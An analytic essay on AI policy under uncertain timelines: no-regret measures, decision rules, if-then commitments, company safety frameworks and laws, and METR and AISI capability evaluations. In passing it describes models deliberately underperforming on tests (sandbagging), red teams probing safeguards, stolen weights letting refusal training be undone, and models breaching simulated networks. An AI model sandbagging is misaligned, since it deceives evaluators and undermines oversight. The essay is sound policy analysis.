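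Neither rule uses probabilities, but expected value does. If *p* is the probability that powerful AI comes soon, the modest package beats the heavy measures when

−80*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > −30*p* − 20(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is below one third. Someone who prefers the modest package on these grounds is assuming that early arrival is less than 33% likely, even if they have never made a forecast.

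Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but its choice between two policies can depend on a third that nobody wants. Suppose an official adds the option of speeding AI up, which loses 200 if powerful AI comes soon and gains 50 if it comes late. Its worst regret is 170, so the rule would never select it. But it raises the best payoff in the late scenario from 5 to 50, which raises the worst regret of the heavy measures from 25 to 70. The worst regret of the modest package is still 50, so the rule switches from the heavy measures to the modest package, although neither policy has changed. Minimax regret and maximin also give a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one, so whoever lists the scenarios has a lot of influence over the result.

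### The maximin argument for regulating AI

Tokson applies maximin to AI regulation. He argues that if AI creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe and regulation would reduce it, policymakers should regulate now instead of waiting until someone can measure the risk. He says this view is widely held among scholars of regulation, and points out that governments already act on rough estimates of the risks from pandemics, climate change and genetic modification. He supported SB 1047, a California bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI models.

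To show that the risk is more than trivial, Tokson cites a survey in which, by his account, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or more. Other expert groups have given lower estimates, such as the median of 3% in the 2022 forecasting tournament. But even 3% is hardly trivial for such an event, so the premise does not depend on this one survey.

It is harder to show that regulation improves the worst case. Some critics argue that strict controls would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one flaw or theft could affect everybody. If we add a scenario like that to the table, with a payoff of −120 for the heavy measures and −80 for the modest package, maximin selects the modest package. An inventive opponent can nearly always think of some way for a policy to end in disaster, and deciding which of these scenarios are plausible enough to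 count requires a forecast.

Tokson also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimated that it would prevent more benefit than harm from AI. This is sensible, but it is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Strict maximin would require regulation whenever it improved the worst case, however many benefits were lost in the other cases.

### Clark's two lists

In March 2025 Jack Clark, in *Import AI 405*, sorted AI policies by how they would look if his expectations about timing were wrong. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had until then advocated policies that he thought would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

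- an ecosystem of outside organisations that measure and evaluate AI
- government monitoring of the economy for changes caused by AI
- investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- better security at the companies developing the most advanced AI

Clark called these minimal "no regret" actions. But he was increasingly worried that powerful AI might arrive at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and he thought these actions would "almost certainly not" be sufficient if it did. He then considered stronger actions that people would probably regret if powerful AI arrived late.

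One was a massive increase in security at AI companies. It would make hacking and insider threats less likely, but it would also slow research and make life unpleasant for staff, and companies might abandon it after a while. Another was to require outside testing before a model's release, which in Clark's view would add costly friction and could provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047. The last was to publicise or demonstrate particular misuses of AI. This might persuade politicians to act, but a demonstration could give someone the idea of attempting the misuse, and if the misuses never happened, people would take later warnings less seriously.

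Both lists include security, in different amounts, and testing, which is voluntary on one and compulsory on the other. Whether a measure is "no regret" therefore depends partly on how extensive or strict it is. Basic laboratory security prevents a lot of theft for little money. Each further layer costs more and prevents less, until only someone who expects powerful AI soon would pay for the next one.

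Clark's employer also has an interest in how measures are classified. AI companies need chips and electricity, which Clark put on the "no regret" list, and they would pay for much of the compulsory testing, which he put on the other list. This is a reason to check the lists item by item, though it does not mean he is wrong.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's four groups

Narayanan and Kapoor expect something very different from what worries Clark. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and that people will remain in control of it. They advise governments to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They then sort policies for resilience into four groups:

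- **Society in general:** protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and equitable labour markets.
- **Groundwork for later action:** research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
- **Direct defences:** early-warning systems, defences against known AI risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
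- **Decentralisation:** competition between AI companies, openly released models, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call every measure they propose except decentralisation "no regret". They write that decentralisation would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it, and they advise governments to get better at changing course in case AI develops differently from how they expect.

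By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, decentralisation could do harm if their main assumption is wrong, so recommending it requires a forecast. Suppose that releasing a model openly does 10 units of good if AI stays normal and 40 units of harm if superintelligent AI arrives. The expected gain is 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, where *p* is now the probability of superintelligence, and it is positive only if *p* is below 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating *p*. But a government that follows their advice is still betting that *p* is low. It can reverse some decentralising measures, for example by merging two regulators again, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

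Clark's "no regret" list and theirs have much in common, including more monitoring and more money for learning about AI's risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also recommends evaluation standards, monitoring infrastructure and safety research as robust investments. Since people with such different expectations support the same measures, the case for them probably doesn't depend on anyone's timeline. These people may still have overlooked some of the costs.

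### Looking for hidden costs

Climate economists have argued for decades about whether no-regret measures are as cheap as they look. The IPCC admitted in 2001 that most studies had left out some side effects and some implementation costs, and the IPCC (2007) repeated the point.

If a measure saves money but nobody has taken it, the IPCC reasoned, some market or institution must be failing. A government must also be able to correct that failure for less than the correction is worth. Economic models that assume an efficient economy therefore leave no room for free emissions cuts, while engineering studies that start from existing waste find many.

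An AI company bears the whole cost of thorough safety tests, while much of the benefit goes to the public, so it will probably test too little unless someone else pays or requires it to. That is a good reason for public spending on evaluation. Companies that sell chips or electricity already profit from building more capacity, so a government that wants to help them should first identify what is holding them back.

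The table applies the test to measures that Clark lists as "no regret" and to measures in the groups that Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret."

| Measure | Benefit if powerful AI comes late or never | Hidden cost to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of AI | More reliable products | False reassurance if the tests miss a danger |
| Monitoring the economy | Better policy on jobs and taxes | Money and staff |
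| Chips and electricity | Economic growth | Faster AI development |
| Security at AI companies | Less theft and espionage | Slower research if security is very strict |
| Transparency requirements | Better-informed customers and regulators | Compliance costs and political conflict |
| Incentives for defenders to adopt AI | Fewer ordinary cyberattacks | Dependence on a few shared models |
| Free press and equitable labour markets | Nearly all of the benefit | Money, and disagreement about what helps |

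Economic monitoring most easily qualifies as a no-regret measure. It costs little, it is useful in any decade, and it is hard to see how it could make a catastrophe worse.

Labour policy is harder to classify as no regret. A socialist and a libertarian could agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about whether a new labour law leaves society better off, because they value its effects differently. People can also disagree about which benefits to credit to a policy. The IPCC describes such a dispute over carbon taxes. Supporters counted it as a benefit that the revenue would let governments cut other taxes. Critics replied that governments should remove bad taxes anyway, so the gain didn't belong to climate policy. Similarly, if a country ought to protect its free press whatever happens with AI, the protection is worth having, but AI adds little to the case for it.

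Inaction is an easy standard to beat because the comparison assumes that unspent money has no other use. Suppose the same money would have achieved benefits worth 8 in, say, hospitals, and the modest package's payoffs leave this out. Subtracting the 8 lowers the payoffs to −88 if AI comes soon and −3 if it comes late. The package is now 12 better than waiting in the early scenario but 3 worse in the late one, so it is worth adopting only if the probability of early arrival is above 3 ÷ (3 + 12), or 20%. The decision therefore depends on a forecast, which seemed unnecessary before other uses of the money were counted. Analysts have to repeat this calculation for each resilience project, since the other uses of the money differ.

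Savage's businessman could ignore the election because buying a property would not change who won, but building chip factories and power stations could bring powerful AI forward. Suppose the probability of early arrival is 20% if the government waits, for an expected payoff of −20. The modest package would improve this to −12 if the probability stayed the same. But if the package includes chips and electricity and raises the probability to 30%, its expected payoff is −80 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = −20.5, slightly worse than waiting, even though the package beats waiting in each scenario. Supporters of the investment can reply that companies would otherwise build the capacity abroad, so the investment would change the date very little. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on a forecast, so chips and electricity don't belong on a list of measures that work whatever one believes about timelines.

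A law to protect whistleblowers costs the government almost nothing, but it takes up political attention, including committee time and goodwill that its supporters could have used for something else. Transparency requirements also restrict companies. Narayanan and Kapoor call transparency unconditionally helpful for reducing risk, but they add that policymakers will have to balance the interests of industry against those of others. They also note that the fight over SB 1047 united opponents of AI safety regulation, which suggests that one bill can make the next harder to pass.

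Once a government adopts a modest package, the public may wrongly conclude that it has dealt with the problem. Suppose early arrival is 50% likely, and the expected payoffs are −50 for waiting, −37.5 for the modest package and −25 for the full programme, which adds the heavy measures. Without the modest package, alarmed legislators might have a 60% chance of adopting the full programme, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × (−25) + 0.4 × (−50) = −35. That is better than −37.5, so passing the modest package would do harm if it ended all interest in going further. But the modest package could also make further action easier, since a country with experienced AI evaluators can introduce compulsory testing much sooner than one without them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI, and the answer probably varies from measure to measure.

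### Whether no-regret measures are enough

The United States tried a no-regrets climate policy for most of the 1990s. George H. W. Bush's administration published a plan in December 1992 that consisted of mostly voluntary programmes whose main purpose was to save energy and reduce air pollution (Parker and Blodgett 2008, *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy*). Officials projected that greenhouse gas emissions would rise by 1.4–6% between 1990 and 2000 with the plan, compared with 13% under business as usual, but emissions rose by 14.3%.

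The Clinton administration replaced this in 1993 with a larger plan of nearly 50 programmes, which it expected to bring emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000. By 1997 it projected a 13% rise instead. Officials had lowered their estimate of the programmes' savings from 109 million to 76 million tonnes of carbon equivalent, and had raised their estimate of emissions without the programmes by 157 million tonnes. More than four-fifths of the shortfall therefore came from a bad forecast of the baseline. The administration blamed unexpected economic growth and Congress's failure to fund the programmes fully.

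Many of the programmes may still have paid for themselves through lower energy bills. The mistake was to expect them to be enough. That expectation depended on a forecast of economic growth, and calling the programmes "no regrets" did not test the forecast. Bert Bolin, who chaired the panel that Baker addressed in 1989, warned at the time that energy efficiency alone would not be sufficient.

It is harder to say whether the plans also crowded out stronger policy. Parker and Blodgett note that the plans allowed both administrations to have a climate policy without asking Congress for new powers. But a tougher plan might well have failed too. The first Bush administration had already refused binding targets, and in 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that limited emissions only in developed countries.

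No-regret measures for AI may also take effect too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that many of its recommended preparations may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some heads of AI companies predict. Clark's doubts in March 2025 were about the same period. An evaluation institute that needs four years to hire and train staff is a good investment if human-level AI arrives in 2035 but of little use if it arrives in 2027, although it passes the no-regret test in both cases.

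After a careful check for hidden costs, the "no regret" label can justify adopting the modest package over doing nothing. It cannot show that the package is the best use of the money, or that a government should stop there. Adding the heavy measures gains 50 if powerful AI comes soon and loses 25 if it comes late, so they are worth adding only if early arrival is more than one third likely. Ege Erdil's estimate of the chance of runaway AI progress within three years is below one third, and Daniel Kokotajlo's is above it. If they used those estimates in the table, both would vote for the modest package, but only Kokotajlo would vote to add the heavy measures.

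## How if-then commitments work

An if-then commitment is a rule that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. Someone who opposes heavy safety measures today might still accept such a rule, because it introduces them only once AI can do something dangerous. Companies can adopt these rules voluntarily, and governments can impose them.

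Holden Karnofsky gave an early full statement of if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, so the primer is an advocate's account, though a candid one.

### The parts of a commitment

Every commitment starts from a threat. In Karnofsky's main example, an AI model gives a novice expert advice on making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the necessary expertise, and very few of those want to use it to kill. If anyone could consult such a model, many more people would be able to attempt an attack.

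The tripwire is the capability named in the "if" part. Here it is the ability to advise a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing tripwires. The safeguards should be hard to build, since developers can introduce easy ones straight away without a conditional rule. The possible damage should also be very large, with a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents. Karnofsky's six candidates are advising novices on weapons, strengthening a state's weapons programme, strengthening its cyber operations, finding or exploiting software flaws much faster, making mass persuasion much cheaper,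 and automating AI research.

Developers then need tests that show how close a model is to the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give some novices the model and others only ordinary resources, and compare how many complete the dangerous task, but nobody could run it safely. Researchers can use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty instead, though these are slow and expensive. Most tests are much easier, such as sets of questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, so easy tests stop being reassuring as models improve. Karnofsky suggests preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. If a model passes those, developers should assume it may well have the dangerous capability.

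Tests can also overstate or understate a model's abilities. A model may do well because it has memorised similar problems, or badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools. It may even underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

Because of these errors, a commitment can include a safety buffer, which requires action once tests suggest that the tripwire is near. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that Astra did have them. By acting on its doubts, OpenAI gained 25 days. How large the buffer should be depends on how fast models improve and how long the safeguards take to build. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer, measured in computing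 power adjusted for better algorithms, but the company dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

The weapons example calls for two safeguards. Even a determined user must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Theft matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. To check the first safeguard, a "red team" tries to get around it, and the developer counts it as sufficient only if the red team fails. Security is harder to certify because a single weak point can let a thief in despite strong protections elsewhere.

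If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must delay. In Karnofsky's example, the developer is not allowed to release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development when tests show the tripwire is close. Without the required delay, the commitment would only be a plan to build safeguards.

Some commitments include an escape clause, which lets a company drop its promise if a competitor that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. The reasoning is that a careful company's pause would achieve little if a careless competitor took the lead. But an escape clause weakens the promise, because the company itself judges how close its rivals are and has a commercial reason to judge them close. If several companies have such clauses, one company's departure can release all the others.

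### Why people who disagree can accept the same rule

Karnofsky's central argument is that an if-then commitment can appeal both to people who expect a dangerous capability soon and to people who expect it much later or never. Those who expect it soon think the commitment will quickly bring in important safeguards, while those who think it will never arrive expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

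Suppose that testing costs 1 unit and the safeguards cost 20. If the capability arrives and no safeguards are in place, the expected harm is 100, and the safeguards would prevent all of it. The table compares building the safeguards now with building them only if the tests find the capability. (The figures are illustrative, and each shows the expected gain over doing nothing.)

| Probability that the capability arrives | Build safeguards now | If-then commitment |
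|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20 | −1 |
| 5% | −15 | +3 |
| 50% | +30 | +39 |
| 90% | +70 | +71 |

The break-even probability is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%, for building the safeguards now, but only 1 ÷ (100 − 20), or 1.25%, for the if-then commitment. Anyone whose estimate is above 1.25% should support the commitment. Someone who is certain that the capability will never arrive loses only 1 unit, so the commitment is low-regret but not strictly no-regret.

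Both sides still have to agree on a conditional forecast that the capability, if it existed, would be dangerous enough to justify the safeguards. Someone who thinks novices would fail even with an expert adviser, perhaps because they could not obtain the materials, has no reason to accept the tripwire. The calculation also assumes that the tests are accurate and that developers can have the safeguards ready in time.

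Inaccurate tests increase the sceptic's expected loss. If the buffer is wide enough to cause a false alarm in a quarter of the cases where the capability never arrives, that loss rises from 1 to 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6, and the break-even probability rises from 1.25% to about 7%. A wider buffer reduces the risk of missing a danger, but it makes the rule less attractive to sceptics, who were supposed to lose little by agreeing to it.

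The same reasoning can narrow the dispute over the ban on open models that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. An if-then rule would let developers release models openly until one reached the tripwire, so the two sides could argue about where to set the tripwire and how to test for it. They might still disagree, since open release has large benefits. Karnofsky accepts that some risks could justify tighter security for private models but not a ban on open ones.

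Karnofsky also acknowledges that people who think the danger is huge and imminent may find the compromise too weak, since no test can prove that a model lacks a capability. If-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents, where watching and responding may work better than committing in advance.

### What the leading companies have promised

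In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it would keep the risks below them. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to seek advice from governments and other trusted bodies, but would choose the thresholds themselves.

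The main frameworks now differ a good deal. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has "High" and "Critical" thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". In 2024 it decided case by case which safeguards each level required, but by September 2025 it recommended a security level for each capability level.

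| Company | What triggers action | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons, potential for sabotage by AI, or automated research | Planned protections and published risk reports, with a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability in any of three areas | At High, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development too, and a halt until the company has specified them | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
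| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Early-warning tests for critical capability levels | A response plan, and a reviewed safety argument before general release | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI's framework is closest to Karnofsky's form because it pairs each threshold with specific requirements. The "then" part of its Critical threshold is the simplest, requiring OpenAI to stop developing the model until suitable standards exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so it may not keep these rules much longer.

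Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its own safeguards fall short. It says it cannot follow its recommendations for the whole industry on its own, because the total risk depends on what other developers do. Its current policy relies heavily on disclosure. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify them. If a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

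The companies set different thresholds for similar capabilities. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is a superhuman AI researcher, or several months in which AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is AI that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to accelerate further. A threefold speed-up could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled is relevant evidence, but Anthropic decides whether a doubling meets its threshold.

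All three companies judge their own tests and safeguards. A director or an outside reviewer may object, but no outsider can declare that a model has reached a company's tripwire and force the company to act.

### What the law adds

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky had hoped for this sequence, in which companies try out commitments before governments enforce the ones that work. So far, though, the laws mostly require companies to write and follow their own rules, and none sets a specific tripwire.

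California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how it reduces the risks. The company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small for a company of this size.

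New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach. An earlier version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was closer to a legal tripwire, but the final version left it out.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must examine the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must define tiers of risk based on capabilities, including at least one tier that their models have not reached, and allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The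 code therefore contains most parts of an if-then commitment, but each company still chooses its tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable.

A company that breaks its published framework can therefore face a penalty as well as embarrassment. This improves on a voluntary promise, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The legal document may also be narrower than the voluntary one. Anthropic handles SB 53's specific definitions in separate compliance documents, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, while keeping its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond those rules. A company could break its more ambitious policy without necessarily breaking the law.

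Legislators had a good reason not to write tripwires into law, because the tests were changing so quickly that a detailed law could have locked in bad ones. In 2024, Karnofsky thought it was probably too early to prescribe specific commitments. But if a company can raise its threshold when a model approaches it, the law guarantees only that the public will learn of the change.

The federal government may adopt stronger rules. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embed evaluators in AI companies, and limit the speed of AI development. A federal law could also weaken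 protection if it replaced stricter state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that an earlier draft bill leaked from Anthropic was clearly better than nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### Triggers other than capability

Regulators often use computing power as a trigger because it is easy to measure and developers know roughly how much they will use before they start training. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. As algorithms improve, a smaller model can acquire a capability that once required a much larger one, while a huge model trained only to forecast the weather may be harmless. Computing power works better for deciding which developers must run tests than for deciding which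 safeguards a model needs.

An incident trigger requires action after something has gone wrong. Nobody has to predict which capability will be dangerous, so it can catch threats that no tripwire covers. It may come too late to prevent a catastrophe, but a small incident can warn of a larger one. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incidents and capabilities can also prompt action together. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities as signs of growing risk.

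Competitors' conduct can loosen or tighten a company's obligations. OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Anthropic's conditions work in the other direction. If it is clearly ahead in building AI that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

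A company can also impose a delay without any test. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Nobody has to decide whether a model has reached a tripwire, so a mistaken test cannot prevent the delay. But a harmless model must wait as long as a dangerous one, and 14 days may be too short to build a missing safeguard.

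## The forecasts that if-then commitments still need

Supporters of if-then commitments often say that people can accept them without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, argues that they let companies "sidestep that debate" and discuss specific threats, tests and safeguards instead. Painter is METR's policy director and has helped many companies write such policies.

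The claim is true of the commitment itself, which contains no date. But Painter also describes the policies as a roadmap of what a company must have ready by the time each capability arrives. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment imagines a company that expects the tripwire capability "in N years" and hires staff accordingly, and N is a timeline forecast. Even a company that never estimates N relies on five other forecasts:

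- which capabilities will be dangerous
- in what order capabilities will appear
- how fast capability will grow between tests
- how long safeguards will take to build
- whether the safeguards will work

None of these forecasts requires an estimate of P(doom). Forecasters can also check most of them against events within a year or two and learn from their mistakes. But a large error in any one of them can make the commitment fail.

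### Dangerous capabilities and their warning signs

A company can test only for threats that somebody has thought of. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list the assumptions behind safety tests, starting with the assumption that the testers have considered every relevant threat. They think testers might be able to justify this assumption for human misuse, if the testers can find every route an attacker would find, but that it is much harder to justify for an AI system acting on its own, which may notice routes no human has considered.

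Companies have already had to revise their lists. Painter recalls that some early policies addressed the risk of AI that could spread across the internet and pay for its own computing through fraud. Painter now considers automated AI research a more important threshold and thinks the first policies omitted it. Public benchmarks have similar gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Specialist evaluators such as METR do test models on AI research, so the gap in testing as a whole is smaller than that figure suggests.

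Karnofsky replies that nobody needs perfect foresight, because many threats call for the same safeguards. Strong security for a model's weights, for example, would also help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. This is a good point, but an if-then commitment requires that security only once a model nears a known tripwire. If an unforeseen danger comes first, the commitment won't yet require the company to have the security in place.

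Developers also need to know which capabilities come before the dangerous ones, so that they can test for the earlier ones as warning signs. Sometimes the order is fairly obvious. Barnett and Thiergart expect a model to manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. For many other capabilities, nobody has a reliable way to predict the order. A warning sign and the dangerous capability might appear together because they result from the same improvement, which would leave no time to act.

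### Calculating the safety buffer

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a certain level of capability, and its developer wants the safeguards ready by then. The developer tests its models every *m* months. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test, so the developer finds out *m* months later and then needs another *L* months to build the safeguards. If capability doubles every *d* months, it doubles (*L* + *m*) ÷ *d* times during this period. The trigger must therefore be below the dangerous level by a factor of

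2^((*L* + *m*) ÷ *d*).

If safeguards take 12 months to build, tests are three months apart and capability doubles every six months, then capability doubles 2.5 times over the combined 15 months. The buffer is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, so the developer should act when a model reaches about 18% of the dangerous level.

If the true doubling time is four months, the same 2.5 doublings take only 10 months, but the developer needs 15. The developer may lose three of those 10 months waiting for the next test, leaving seven for 12 months of work. A buffer of 13.5 would have been enough. If capability does double every six months but the safeguards take 18 months instead of 12, the buffer must also be larger, at 11.3.

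The formula assumes that the developer keeps improving its models while it builds the safeguards. If it pauses development instead, the buffer has to cover only the gap between tests, and a factor of 2^(3 ÷ 6), or 1.4, is enough. Anthropic's first policy worked roughly like this. According to the passage that Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective (algorithm-adjusted) computing power. With its sixfold buffer, a model could exceed the trigger by a factor of four before a test caught it and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. Anthropic would then pause until the safeguards were ready.

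A developer that is really willing to pause doesn't need to forecast how long its safeguards will take. If they aren't ready when needed, it pauses and loses time while competitors without a pause policy continue.

### How fast capability is growing

The best-known evidence on growth comes from METR, which pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks, times them, and gives AI models the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model should complete half of the tasks. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

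In January, METR (2026) published new estimates of how quickly this horizon doubles, using a larger set of tasks. The estimates depend heavily on the starting date. The table shows the buffer formula's results for METR's figures, again with 12 months for the safeguards and three months between tests.

| Period used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Buffer needed | Warning given by a buffer of 5.7 |
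|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 5 | 16 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 11 | 11 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 35 | 7 months |

Fitting the trend to the whole period would give a buffer one seventh as large as fitting it to only the latest years. Both choices are defensible, since the whole period provides more data and the latest years are more relevant if growth has sped up.

Recent forecasts have tended to be too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a mid-January prediction that the longest measured time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after the five-hour model. With ten months of the year left, Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that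 the forecast was much too conservative.

Growth could also speed up after a developer has set its trigger. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's current rate of progress were anything from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If a developer based its buffer on the historical rate, a planned 15-month warning would shrink to between 5 and 11.5 months at those rates.

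The trigger is a level of capability, so the developer must measure the level as well as the rate of growth, and the level is harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a six-month doubling time, an error of that size would add or remove about seven months of warning.

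The uncertainty is even greater for the most capable models. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is this wide because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, so the uncertainty about this one model exceeds the whole buffer of 5.7. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

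A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI models could therefore cross a fivefold buffer much faster in one part of the scale than in another.

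### What a test result says about real danger

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking more directly, by letting AI models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

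*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. Both formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

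AISI's results are strong evidence that the models can break into a fairly well-protected network without human help, but weaker evidence about what a criminal could do with them today. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The results don't show how the models would do against security staff who notice an intruder and respond, or how well the safeguards would stop a criminal from using the models.

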